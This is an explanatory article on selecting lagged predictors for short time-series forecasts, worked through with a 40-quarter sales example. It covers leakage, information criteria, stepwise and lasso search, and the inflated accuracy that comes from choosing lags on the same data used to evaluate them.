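# Choosing Lagged Predictors in Short Time-Series Forecasts, and the Risk of Optimistic Selection

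## Lagged predictors and short series

A time series is a sequence of measurements in date order, such as a company's quarterly sales or a city's daily air quality. The simplest way to forecast a series is from its own past values. For example, if sales change slowly, one quarter's sales help predict the next quarter's. A past value used as an input to the forecast is called a lagged predictor, and its lag is the number of time steps between it and the value being forecast. In quarterly data, the previous quarter is lag 1 and the same quarter a year earlier is lag 4. Lagged predictors can also come from a second series, as when spring advertising helps forecast summer sales.

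Theory rarely determines which lags belong in a model, so forecasters often try many and keep the ones that score best. This usually does modest harm with thousands of observations, but with forty, choosing and evaluating lags on the same data can lead forecasters to report an accuracy that the model will not match on new data.

### From a series to a regression table

Regression needs a table with one row per case, a column for the target and a column for each predictor. To build one from a series, the forecaster writes each value beside the values that came before it. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the result an embedded matrix. For lags 1 to p, each row holds p + 1 consecutive observations and starts one step later than the row above. The table below shows this for six quarters of invented sales and advertising figures, with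 two lags of each.

| Quarter | Sales (target) | Sales, lag 1 | Sales, lag 2 | Advertising, lag 1 | Advertising, lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 53 | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 58 | 51 | 53 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 56 | 58 | 51 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | to forecast | 60 | 56 | 8 | 6 |

Quarters 1 and 2 have no rows of their own, because nobody recorded the quarters before them. A series of n values with a maximum lag of p therefore yields n − p complete rows. With sales as y and advertising as x, the regression is

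$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 y_{t-2} + \gamma_1 x_{t-1} + \gamma_2 x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is whatever the predictors miss. Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the coefficients that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Econometricians call a regression of this shape, on the target's own lags and those of another series, an autoregressive distributed lag model, the subject of the textbook section *Additional Predictors and The ADL Model*.

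The last row of the table is a one-step forecast, made at quarter 6 (the forecast origin) for quarter 7. The number of steps ahead is the forecast horizon, h. At h = 2 the target is quarter 8, and lag 1 is unavailable because quarter 7 has not happened yet. In general, lag j is available only if j is at least h, so a forecast of sales a year ahead from quarterly data (h = 4) cannot use lags 1, 2 or 3.

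There are two ways round the gap. One is to forecast quarter 7 first and put that forecast where the missing value should be, so that any error in it carries forward. The other is to fit a separate regression for each horizon, which MathWorks, the maker of the MATLAB software, describes as estimating the model again with a larger shift between predictors and target. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* writes the second kind as

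$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_k x_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

so that every predictor on the right is already known at time t. The same section separates ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available in advance, from ex-post forecasts, which use later information about the predictors. Only an ex-ante forecast is a genuine one.

Publication delays make further lags unavailable. The first estimate of US gross domestic product (GDP) for the third quarter of 2026 was due on October 29, about a month after the quarter ended, according to the *Release Schedule* of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Anyone forecasting fourth-quarter GDP in mid-October did not have lag 1, the third-quarter figure. The delay was much longer a year earlier, when BEA (2025) cancelled its October estimate after a government shutdown and scheduled the initial one for December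 23, eight days before the fourth quarter ended.

A lagged value can be revised after it is published. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3%. The economist Chinn (2026) put the revision at 0.9 percentage points in a November 25 blog post, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*. Lag 1 for the fourth quarter was therefore missing in mid-October, 3.4% in early November and 4.3% by the end of November. If someone later tests a model as of early November but gives it the 4.3% figure, the test uses information that no forecaster had at the time, which statisticians call leakage.

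A recurrent neural network processes past values one at a time in date order. After each value, it updates an internal state, a list of numbers it uses to compute the forecast. Users normally choose the length of the input window, which is the number of consecutive past steps the network receives, rather than individual lags.

### Forty observations and twelve lags

Suppose the company has ten years of quarterly sales, or 40 observations, and its analyst considers lags from 1 to 12. The first 12 quarters have no lag 12, so 28 complete rows remain. The analyst could keep 39 rows for a model with lag 1 alone, but would then be comparing models on different quarters. OTexts' *Lagged predictors*, from an online forecasting textbook, uses a real example with 40 months of insurance quotations and television advertising at lags 0 to 3. It drops the first three months for all the models so that the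 comparison is fair, then re-estimates the best model on all the data. That comparison leaves out only 3 of the 40 observations, while the sales analyst's leaves out 12, or 30% of the series.

The analyst then splits the 28 rows by date. The first 20 are training data, used to estimate the coefficients by least squares. The last 8, which cover two years of sales, are test data, used once to evaluate the chosen model. A random split would instead put test quarters between training quarters that closely resemble them, which is another source of leakage.

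Choosing between models requires validation data, which is used neither to fit the coefficients nor to compute the final score. Leites, Cerqueira and Soares (2024), in *Lag Selection for Univariate Time Series Forecasting using Deep Learning*, place the validation block directly before the test block and make it the same length. Their shortest collection of monthly series averages about 73 values per series. Applied to the sales data, their layout leaves 12 rows for fitting, 8 for choosing a model and 8 for testing. Twelve rows are too few to determine 12 lag coefficients and an intercept, which helps explain why people with short series skip the validation block.

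There can be many candidate models even with few training rows. If the analyst considers only unbroken runs of lags (lag 1, lags 1 and 2, and so on up to 12), there are 12 models. If any combination is allowed, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty subsets to compare on 20 training rows. Five series with 12 lags each give 60 columns for those 20 rows, so least squares has no unique solution. Because 19 unrelated columns and an intercept are enough to fit 20 training values exactly, a perfect fit is not evidence that the predictors are useful.

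*Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (freerangestats.info, 2017) quotes the statistician Frank Harrell on a common rule of thumb, which is to keep the number of candidate predictors below a tenth or a twentieth of the sample size. This number includes candidates that the final model drops. With 20 training rows, the rule allows one or two candidates.

That count is generous, too, because it treats the rows as independent. Sales in one quarter resemble sales in the next, a property that statisticians call autocorrelation, so each new observation partly repeats the last. The usual way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it from the variance of an average: correlation between neighbouring values inflates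 that variance, and the effective sample size is the number of independent values whose average would be equally uncertain. For a finite series, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid simulations, gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + 2\left[\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\rho_1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{N}\right)\rho_2 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\,\rho_{N-1}\right]$$

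where ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 at lag 1 and halves with each further step. The 40 quarters are then worth about 14 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 that fades in the same way, they are worth 5.

Those figures apply to estimating an average, and the discount differs for other quantities. A search over a second series' lags relies on something closer to the correlation between two unrelated series. For that correlation, *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) finds that the variance of the estimate grows 9.53-fold when both series have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. Forty quarters would then carry about as much information as four independent observations. A regression that already contains the right lags of its own target is less affected, because its errors are close to independent, but the analyst does not yet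 know which lags those are.

### Measuring a forecast

A forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* distinguishes it from a residual, which is the same subtraction on the training data, where the model has already seen the answer. To turn a set of errors into one number, forecasters commonly use the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

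$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

Errors of 3, −1, 2 and −4 have squares that average 7.5, so the RMSE is about 2.7, in the units of the series. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. With 8 test rows, a single unusual quarter can determine which model has the lowest RMSE.

R² compares the model's squared error with that of a benchmark, usually the mean:

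$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

In-sample R², computed on training data, is the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for. For least squares with an intercept, it lies between 0 and 1. Test R² uses the same formula on test data and falls below zero whenever the model does worse than the benchmark. Stanford MSE 125's course notes *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* describe a regression for daily air quality in Los Angeles that had a test R² of 0.686 over the whole of 2023. With refitting as the year went on and each month's own mean as the benchmark, monthly test R² ranged from 0.609 in August to −0.607 in March.

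The mean is a weak baseline for most series. A better one is the persistence (or naïve) forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. In the Los Angeles data, persistence had an R² of 0.662 over the year, barely below the regression's 0.686, and its average absolute error was slightly smaller (16.1 against 16.4). It is therefore hard to say that the extra predictors helped, even though an R² of 0.686 looks good on its own. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that persistence is in theory the best forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, so any model that beats it on a test set has been lucky.

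### The practice, and what a lag choice is for

Many forecasters fit a model for every candidate set of lags, rank the models by R² or by error on the test data, keep the winner, and report its score as the accuracy to expect. The freerangestats.info author recalls a meeting in which someone recommended a regression version of this, saying to “try the combinations until you get something that fits really well”. The author then ran such a search on three unrelated series, with 110 observations and 62 candidate predictors. The resulting model had an R² of 0.76 and 13 predictors, 8 of them lags of the unrelated series.

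Searching over lags can be a sound way to choose how many to include. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) includes a search that makes rolling forecasts with each candidate number of lags and keeps the one with the lowest RMSE on a recent validation window. But if a study reports accuracy on the same data it used to choose the lags, the result will tend to be too optimistic, because the lowest of many noisy errors is, on average, lower than the chosen model's true error.

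Whether a search for lags has worked depends on its purpose. If the goal is accurate forecasts, any lags that produce them will do. An engineer who wants to know how long a valve change takes to reach the end of a process needs the true delay, so lag 3 is the wrong answer if the truth is lag 2, however well lag 3 predicts. A manager deciding how much stock to hold needs an error estimate that matches, on average, the error the model will make on new data.

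The sales analyst could meet any one of these aims and fail another. If she chooses lag 1 before looking at the data and tests it once on the 8 test rows, she gets an honest but noisy estimate of how well it forecasts, though the forecast may be mediocre. If she tries all 4,095 subsets on those 8 rows, she may still find a decent model, but its score is no longer an honest estimate.

An analyst can choose the wrong delay even when handling the data properly. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, simulated systems in which the output depends on its own previous value and on an input some fixed number of steps back. They fitted a model for each candidate delay, chose the delay with the lowest error on separate data, and compared it with the true delay. Across 5,184 selections in a deliberately hard set of conditions, a small neural network chose the wrong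 delay 38.5% of the time, and least squares, which had the correct form for these systems, did so 37.5% of the time.

The reason is that nearby lags can substitute for each other. In Qian and Qian's model, the extra squared error from using a wrong lag is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true lag and the wrong one after allowing for the latest output. At ρ = 0.9, using the wrong lag adds only 19% as much squared error as leaving the input out. They also prove that the search must find the true delay if the true delay's advantage over the best rival exceeds twice the largest gap between any candidate's measured error and its ideal error. Of the 5,184 neural-network selections, 84 met that condition, and all 84 were right. The condition is even harder to meet with eight test rows, because measured errors tend to be further from ideal errors when there are fewer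 rows.

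## Choosing lags in a regression

The standard ways to choose lags in a regression use correlations, significance tests or a penalty for extra coefficients. They need only the rows used to fit the model, so the sales analyst can choose her lags on the first 20 rows and keep the last 8 for a test. If she gives up the test, she can choose on all 28, but even 28 rows are few for these methods.

### Correlations at each lag

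To estimate the autocorrelation at lag k, the analyst correlates the series with a copy of itself shifted by k steps:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})(y_{t-k}-\bar{y})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

Analysts plot the autocorrelation for each lag and look for tall bars, such as one at lag 4 for a seasonal business. Even when a series has no autocorrelation, the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so analysts usually ignore any bar within ±1.96/√n. For 40 quarters that band is ±0.31, so they would miss a true autocorrelation of 0.25 about two times in three. Each lag also has a 5% chance of falling outside the band by luck, so if none of the 12 lags matters, the chance that at least one does so is about 46%.

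Autocorrelation includes indirect effects. If each quarter's sales equal 0.8 times the previous quarter's plus noise, the autocorrelations are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, although only lag 1 has a direct effect. The partial autocorrelation at lag k removes the indirect effects. It is the coefficient on lag k in a regression on lags 1 to k. In this example it is 0.8 at lag 1 and zero at longer lags. More generally, if a series depends on its own past only up to lag p, its partial autocorrelations are zero beyond p, so an analyst can identify p from a plot of them. The method assumes the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and autocorrelations do not change over time. Sales that trend upwards have high autocorrelations at every short lag, so analysts usually remove the trend first, often by working with changes from one quarter to the next.

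The last large partial autocorrelation gives the longest lag that matters, but it does not show which shorter lags matter. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, simulated a series with a coefficient of 0.4 on lag 1, zero on lag 2 and −0.5 on lag 3. The partial autocorrelation of such a series at lag 2 is −0.27, because the regression behind it leaves out lag 3 and attributes part of that lag's effect to lag 2. They instead measure each lag's relevance by replacing it with an estimate made from other information and recording how much the forecasts change. With 1,000 simulated values, 25 times as many as in the sales series, this measure correctly gave lags 1 and 3 the most weight, both in a linear model and in a recurrent network, a kind of model that ordinary autocorrelations cannot explain.

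### Cross-correlation and prewhitening

For a second series x, such as advertising, the equivalent tool is the cross-correlation, which is the correlation between x at time t − k and the target y at time t. The textbook chapter *Time Series Regression with Correlated Errors* connects it with the search for leading indicators. These are series whose past values help predict the target, so the forecaster does not need to forecast them too.

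Raw cross-correlations are misleading when both series change slowly, because autocorrelation increases their sampling variance. For two unrelated series of 40 quarters, each with an autocorrelation of 0.8 at lag 1 that decays geometrically, the standard deviation of a cross-correlation is 0.34, compared with 0.16 if neither series were autocorrelated. The chance that a cross-correlation at any given lag falls outside the usual ±0.31 band is then about 36% instead of 5%.

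Slow change also blurs a real effect. Suppose advertising x follows the same 0.8 pattern and affects sales only at lag 2. Because advertising two quarters ago resembles advertising one and three quarters ago, the cross-correlations at lags 1 and 3 are 80% as large as the one at lag 2. Prewhitening deals with both problems. The analyst fits an autoregression to x, subtracts its predictions so that only the unpredictable part remains, and then applies the identical filter to y:

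$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t - 0.8\,x_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde{y}_t = y_t - 0.8\,y_{t-1}$$

If y is β times x two quarters earlier plus noise, then ỹ is β times x̃ two quarters earlier plus filtered noise. Since x̃ has no autocorrelation, the cross-correlation is now non-zero only at lag 2, and the usual band is roughly right again. The analyst must apply the same filter to both series. If she filtered only advertising, sales would keep their original persistence, and the effect would spread to lags 3, 4 and beyond.

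The analyst has to estimate the 0.8 from the data, and with 40 quarters its standard error is about 0.1, so some of the persistence usually remains. Prewhitening also assumes that x influences y and not the reverse. If the company sets its advertising budget from last quarter's sales, the cross-correlations combine the effect of advertising on sales with the effect of sales on advertising.

### Testing from the longest lag down

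Correlation plots consider lags one at a time or in a fixed order, whereas a sequential test uses the regression. The analyst fits lags 1 to 12 and tests whether lag 12 adds anything. If not, she drops it and tests lag 11, continuing down until she reaches a lag that is statistically significant. The procedure assumes that the longest candidate is long enough and that every lag below the stopping point belongs in the model.

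The chance of a false alarm grows with each test. Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues, in *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, give the approximate chance of at least one false alarm after i tests, each at significance level γ, as 1 − (1 − γ)ⁱ. For their 21 tests at the 1% level, this is about 19%. For the sales analyst's 12 tests, it is 11% at the 1% level and 46% at the 5% level. They point out that a false alarm at a long lag still leaves the true lags in the chosen model. But with 28 rows, each surplus lag adds a coefficient that the data can barely estimate.

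The first test is also the weakest, because the model is largest at that point. With 12 lags and an intercept, 28 rows leave 15 degrees of freedom (rows minus coefficients). A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the longer and shorter models, does not account for the lost degrees of freedom unless the analyst corrects for them. In the sales example, the correction that Sylvester and colleagues use would multiply the first statistic by 16 instead of 28, reducing it by 43%. They cite earlier studies in which the uncorrected test did especially badly in small samples.

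### AIC, AICc and BIC

An information criterion scores each model by how closely it fits plus a penalty for its size, and the analyst keeps the model with the lowest score. For least squares, the fit term depends on the residual sum of squares, or RSS, which is the total of the squared misses on the fitted rows. With n rows and p estimated quantities (the intercept, the lag coefficients and the error variance), the three common criteria are

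$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2p$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + p\ln n$$

*Model Selection Techniques* (2018) explains that Akaike's information criterion (AIC) approximates the loss on new data by adding a correction to the loss on the data used to fit the model. AICc is a version for small samples. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a heavier penalty. Course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describe BIC as a way to find the model most likely to be true, and AIC as a way to find the one that predicts best.

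Adding one lag raises p by one, so AIC falls only if n ln(RSS/n) drops by more than 2. At n = 28, the new RSS must be less than e^(−2/28) times the old one, a cut of about 7%. For BIC the penalty is ln 28, or 3.33, so the cut must be about 11%. The AICc threshold depends on how many lags the model already has. The table gives these thresholds and the chance that a useless lag meets each one, using the ordinary regression approximation.

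| Criterion | Cut in RSS needed to add lag 2 to lag 1 | Chance a useless lag 2 passes | Cut needed to add lag 12 to lags 1–11 | Chance a useless lag 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6.9% | 19% | 6.9% | 31% |
| AICc | 9.3% | 12% | 25.7% | 4% |
| BIC | 11.2% | 9% | 11.2% | 19% |

AIC and BIC become more likely to accept a useless lag as the model grows, because such a lag reduces RSS by a larger percentage when fewer degrees of freedom remain. At lag 12 the average reduction is about 6%. AICc corrects for this and is stricter than BIC from the fifth lag onwards. If the analyst keeps 8 rows for testing and chooses lags on the other 20, the reduction in RSS needed to add a lag rises to about 10% under AIC and 14% under BIC.

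The best criterion depends on the analyst's purpose. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) explains that, in large samples, BIC finds the true number of lags if it is among the candidates, while AIC keeps a fixed chance of choosing too many but forecasts efficiently when none of the candidates is exactly right. The textbook section *Selecting predictors* recommends AICc, AIC or cross-validation for forecasting, because a true model rarely exists and might not forecast best even if it did. With 28 rows and up to 12 lags, AICc is the safest of the three, since the large-sample theory behind the other two does not apply.

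Sylvester and colleagues compared information criteria and sequential tests on simulated 1,000-point series in which y followed x after a single delay of 7 to 21 steps, and measured how far each method's chosen lag was from the true one. At the lowest of three noise levels, the average error was 0.43 steps for AIC, 0.37 for the corrected sequential test and 10.8 for BIC. At the highest, it was 9.7 for AIC, 0.56 for the sequential test and 12.6 for BIC. The sequential test's averages include only the pairs in which it found a lag (6,399 of 7,200 at the highest noise level), which makes the test look somewhat more accurate than it was.

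BIC probably did badly because, in these models, reaching lag 14 means including every shorter lag of both series, for a total of 28 coefficients. At n = 1,000 these add 193 points to BIC and 56 to AIC, however little the shorter lags contribute. A test that starts from the longest lag avoids this penalty. The result is a warning against using BIC to look for one long delay, but it is weaker evidence about a sales series, where the most useful lags are likely to be short.

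### Fitting every candidate on the same rows

All these comparisons require every candidate model to use the same rows. Software often fits the one-lag model to 39 rows and the 12-lag model to 28 without warning. The fit term in AIC is a sum over rows, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

Suppose the analyst measures sales in thousands of dollars and both models have an average squared error of 25. The one-lag model, fitted to 39 rows, has an AIC of 39 × ln 25 + 6 = 131.5, and the 12-lag model, fitted to 28 rows, has 28 × ln 25 + 28 = 118.1. Lower is better, so AIC favors the 12-lag model by 13 points, although it has 11 more coefficients and the same average error. If the analyst records the same sales in millions, the average squared error becomes 0.000025, its logarithm is negative, and AIC favors the one-lag model by 139 points. When both models use the same rows, a change of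 units adds the same constant to both scores and cannot alter the choice.

Dividing each score by its number of rows would remove the dependence on units, but the two models' scores would still be based on different quarters. If sales were unusually steady in the first three years, the one-lag model would look better just because its sample includes those years.

Ng and Perron (2005), in *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, varied three such details: whether the number of rows stayed fixed across models, whether the error variance was adjusted for the number of coefficients, and how the penalty depended on the sample size. In their finite-sample simulations, the number of lags that AIC and BIC selected was sensitive to these choices. The second detail matters in the sales example, where dividing RSS by the degrees of freedom instead of by n raises the cut in RSS needed for AIC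 to accept a twelfth lag from 7% to 13%. Two programs can therefore use the same criterion on the same 28 rows and choose different lags.

The insurance example from OTexts follows the rule by comparing all four models on the same 37 months. The AICc was 68.5 with advertising at lag 0, 60.0 with lags 0–1, 62.8 with lags 0–2 and 65.5 with lags 0–3, so lags 0–1 were best. Refitted on all 40 months, that model has an AICc of 65.4. Comparing this figure with the other models' 37-month scores would wrongly suggest that lags 0–2 were better.

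Under the common-sample rule, the longest candidate lag determines how many rows every model loses. Raising the maximum lag from 4 to 12 removes 8 more rows, even if the analyst ends up choosing lag 1. It is therefore worth having a reason for the longest lag before comparing the candidates.

### Stepwise search and the lasso

So far the candidates have been runs of consecutive lags. Allowing any combination of the 12 lags gives 4,095 candidates, so many analysts use stepwise search, which adds or drops one predictor at a time. The course notes *Model Selection* (2019) describe this search as following a single path through the models, with only one model of each size. A search that starts from all 12 lags fits at most 78 smaller models.

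The freerangestats.info search over 62 candidates selected 8 lags of series unrelated to the target. The author differenced the three unrelated series to remove their trends, and the candidates were 20 lags of each series plus the current values of the two supposed predictors. Differencing and lagging reduced the 110 observations to 89 complete rows. The stepwise search started from the full model and removed the weakest predictors until the rest met its criterion. The final model also contained lags 1 to 5 of the target, and its adjusted R² (which allows for the number of predictors) was 0.72. Three of the 8 false lags had p-values below 0.002, so the output appeared to give strong evidence that the first unrelated series affected the target 17 periods later.

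Those p-values are invalid because the search kept the predictors that had small ones. In the full regression with all 62 predictors, none of the unrelated lags was significant, and they became significant only as the search removed neighbouring lags. A stiffer penalty would not necessarily have helped. The author's code added a penalty of 4.7 per coefficient, slightly more than BIC would at 89 rows (4.5), and the 8 false lags still survived. Such a penalty suits one comparison between two models, but a search makes many comparisons and keeps the best score, which may be due to chance. Even in the sales example, if no lag mattered and the analyst tried each of the 12 alone, at least one would lower AIC about 90% of the time and BIC about 64%, assuming the lags are independent.

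The lasso offers a different kind of control. It fits all the coefficients at once but adds their absolute size to the quantity it minimizes:

$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

A larger λ shrinks the coefficients further towards zero and makes many of them exactly zero, which removes those lags from the model. Analysts usually choose λ by the error on held-out data. Shrinkage makes the coefficients too small on average, but they vary less from one sample to another. Ridge regression penalizes the squared coefficients instead, so it shrinks every coefficient and drops no lags.

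In the freerangestats.info simulation, the lasso reduced nearly all the unrelated coefficients to zero and kept lags 1 and 2 of the target. Its forecast for the next 12 periods resembled those from two simpler models, while the full and stepwise regressions both predicted a sharp fall. The author rightly calls this an illustration, because it used one simulated dataset and had no later values of the target to check the forecasts against. The failure of stepwise search follows from well-known theory, so it would probably recur. The lasso's success is less certain to recur, because neighbouring lags are highly correlated and a small change in the data can make the lasso swap one for another. The lasso also can't keep more predictors than there are rows, but with the analyst's training data that limit still allows up to 20.

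Bayesian methods can choose predictors and lags together. Manna and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Models for Joint Selection of Features and Auto-Regressive Lags*, give each coefficient a prior distribution that is either tightly concentrated at zero or spread widely, and then estimate the probability that the coefficient belongs to the wide distribution. One pass selects predictors and their lags, and a second selects lags of the regression's errors. Across their simulations, the method classified between 94% and 99% of coefficients correctly. Most of the coefficients were truly zero, however, so a method that chose nothing would still classify 90% correctly when 5 of 50 predictors mattered. In that case, theirs found about 4.5 of the 5 on average. The simulations also used 500 observations, so they are weak evidence about how the method would perform on a series of 40.

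### Lags from subject knowledge

A forecaster can avoid much of the search by fixing the lags before looking at the data. If a disease has an incubation period of one to two weeks, someone forecasting weekly cases has good reason to use infections at lags 1 and 2 and no reason to use lag 9. According to OTexts, advertising may go on affecting sales after a campaign ends, and a new safety policy may reduce accidents at once but have less effect as employees get used to it. Forecasters can also use such knowledge to restrict the shape of the effect, for example by requiring each lag's coefficient to be smaller than the one before.

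The sales analyst might choose lag 1, because sales change slowly, and lag 4, because customers buy seasonally. This leaves two candidates instead of 12, which is within the rule of thumb for 20 training rows, and lets the regression use 36 quarters instead of 28. She could still be wrong about the lags, and choosing them in advance won't reveal the mistake.

The knowledge must also come from outside the series. If the analyst notices a bump at lag 4 in the autocorrelation plot and then remembers that her customers are seasonal, she has chosen the lag from the data and explained it afterwards. An incubation period estimated from the outbreak being forecast has the same problem.

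### The best forecast and the true delay

Subject knowledge matters most when the analyst wants to know the delay itself, because a search for the best forecast can choose the wrong delay even when the data are handled soundly. Simulations by Qian and Qian showed this, and their theory explains how a lag can be nearly indistinguishable from others by its forecasts and still be recoverable from the data.

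In their simpler model, the output Y equals α times an input U from d steps earlier, plus noise with variance σ². Suppose there are two possible delays, and using the wrong one adds Δ to the average squared forecast error. If α and σ are known, even the best possible method for picking the delay from n rows goes wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n\,\Delta}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Forecast accuracy depends on Δ alone, while recovery depends on n times Δ. Take σ = 1 and Δ = 0.04, so that the wrong delay makes the squared error only 4% worse. With 500 rows, the best method picks the wrong delay about 1% of the time, and with 28 rows about 30% of the time. A forecaster would hardly notice the difference between the two delays in either case.

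Refitting further reduces the difference in error between the right and wrong delays. The second model adds the output's own previous value, as most lag regressions do. In one of its settings, replacing the right delay with the wrong one raised the squared error by 0.069, but by only 0.046 once the other coefficients were refitted. Every method that compares fitted models, including AIC and the sequential tests, measures only the smaller increase.

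The high error rates in the main experiment came from a deliberately difficult grid of 72 systems, which varied in noise, input strength and how closely neighbouring inputs resembled each other. Training sets had 16 to 256 observations, and the separate sets used to choose the delay had 8 to 128. In a milder version with more data, 99.7% of selections were correct. Forecast error can therefore identify a delay, but the sales analyst's 20 training rows and 8 test rows are at or near the smallest sizes in the main experiment. Increasing the selection set from 8 to 128 observations brought measured errors closer to their ideal values in 1,430 of 1,728 least-squares comparisons.

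An engineer who controls the input can also reduce the risk of picking the wrong delay by varying the input at random. In the simpler model, Δ is on average proportional to 1 minus the correlation between the input at the two delays. If a valve moves slowly, the correlation between neighbouring delays is perhaps 0.9. Moving the valve at random reduces that correlation to zero and makes Δ ten times as large. In the 28-row example, this would cut the chance of picking the wrong delay from 30% to about 5%. The sales analyst could vary advertising in the same way, but she has no such control over past sales.

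## What R² says about a lag

On the rows used for fitting, R² rises when a lag enters the model, whether or not the lag matters. Choosing the lags with the highest R² on those rows therefore doesn't work even as a rough guide, though many analysts do this instead of using the tests and penalties.

### Adding a lag never lowers R²

When the analyst adds a lag to a regression on the same rows, least squares can always give it a coefficient of zero and reproduce the old fit. It picks another value only if that makes the squared misses smaller, so in-sample R² cannot fall. The increase is

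$$R^2_{\text{new}} = R^2_{\text{old}} + (1 - R^2_{\text{old}})\,r^2$$

where r is the partial correlation between the new lag and the target, allowing for the lags already in the model. In a finite sample r is almost never exactly zero, so R² almost always rises. If the new lag is pure noise, r² averages 1 divided by the number of rows minus the coefficients already fitted. For a first lag on the analyst's 28 rows, that is 1/27, or about 0.04. Twelve useless lags together have an expected R² of 12/27, or 0.44, and on the 20 training rows alone it is 12/19, or 0.63.

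Adjusted R² corrects for this. With n rows and k lags, it is

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

If all the lags are useless and the analyst chose them in advance, adjusted R² averages zero, however many there are. It can fall when a lag is added, and rises only if the new lag's t-statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error) is above 1 or below −1. This happens about a third of the time with a useless lag, so adjusted R² is a more lenient test than AIC or BIC.

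The k in the formula is the number of lags in the model being scored. An analyst who tries 12 one-lag models and reports the best one still enters k = 1, the same as someone who tried only that lag.

### The best of twelve useless lags

Suppose none of the 12 lags has any connection with sales, and the lags are independent of each other. Write F(r) for the chance that one useless lag has an R² below r. The chance that all 12 do is F(r)¹², so the median of the highest R² is the value at which

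$$F(r)^{12} = 0.5, \qquad F(r) = 0.5^{1/12} \approx 0.944$$

The typical winning lag is thus at about the 94th percentile of the distribution for a single lag. With 28 rows, that means a t-statistic of 2.0 and an R² of 0.13.

| On 28 rows, no lag matters | One lag fixed in advance | Best of 12 lags |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Median adjusted R² | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| R² exceeded 5% of the time | 0.14 | 0.27 |

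An adjusted R² of 0.10 looks like a modest but real effect, and the best lag usually beats a model with no lags even under BIC. If the analyst searches for the best lag on the 20 training rows instead, its median R² rises to 0.19.

Neighbouring lags of a real series are correlated, so searching 12 of them inflates the best R² less than searching 12 independent predictors would. Searching over combinations of lags inflates it more than searching single lags does.

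The last row of the table is the kind of correction that Foster, Smith and Whaley (1997) developed in *Assessing Goodness-of-Fit of Asset Pricing Models* for finance, where researchers search many economic series for predictors of security returns. They studied the distribution of the highest R² when a researcher chooses k of m candidate predictors, and gave a procedure for raising the critical value to account for the search. A lag with an R² of 0.20 would be significant at the 5% level if the sales analyst had chosen it beforehand, but not if it was the best of 12.

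Larger searches have been studied since at least 1980, when Rencher and Pun simulated choosing the best subset of predictors. Kennedy reports in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* that they found selection can double the expected R². In one of their settings, described in *Honest confidence intervals for the error variance in stepwise regression*, they chose 4 of 40 predictors with only 10 observations. In the sales example, the best lag's average R² is about four times that of a lag fixed in advance, because the fixed lag's average is only 0.04.

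### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed what happens when an analyst screens predictors and then reports the final regression as if there had been no screening. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and regressed one column on the other 50. He then ran a second regression using only the predictors with p-values below 0.25.

Freedman did this 10 times, and Alexej (2017) did it 1,000 times in *Freedman’s paradox*. The first regressions had an average R² of 0.50, which is what 50 useless predictors should produce on 100 rows. The F-test, which tests whether the predictors jointly explain anything, had an average p-value of 0.50, so it correctly showed no evidence that they did. In the second regressions, R² fell to 0.31, but the average F-statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and its average p-value dropped to 0.011.

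The first regression, with all 50 predictors, has an adjusted R² of zero. Screening at the 25% level leaves about 12 or 13 predictors, with an R² of 0.31 and an adjusted R² of about 0.21. If Freedman had picked that many in advance, they would have had an R² of about 0.13 and an adjusted R² of zero, so the adjustment fails only after screening.

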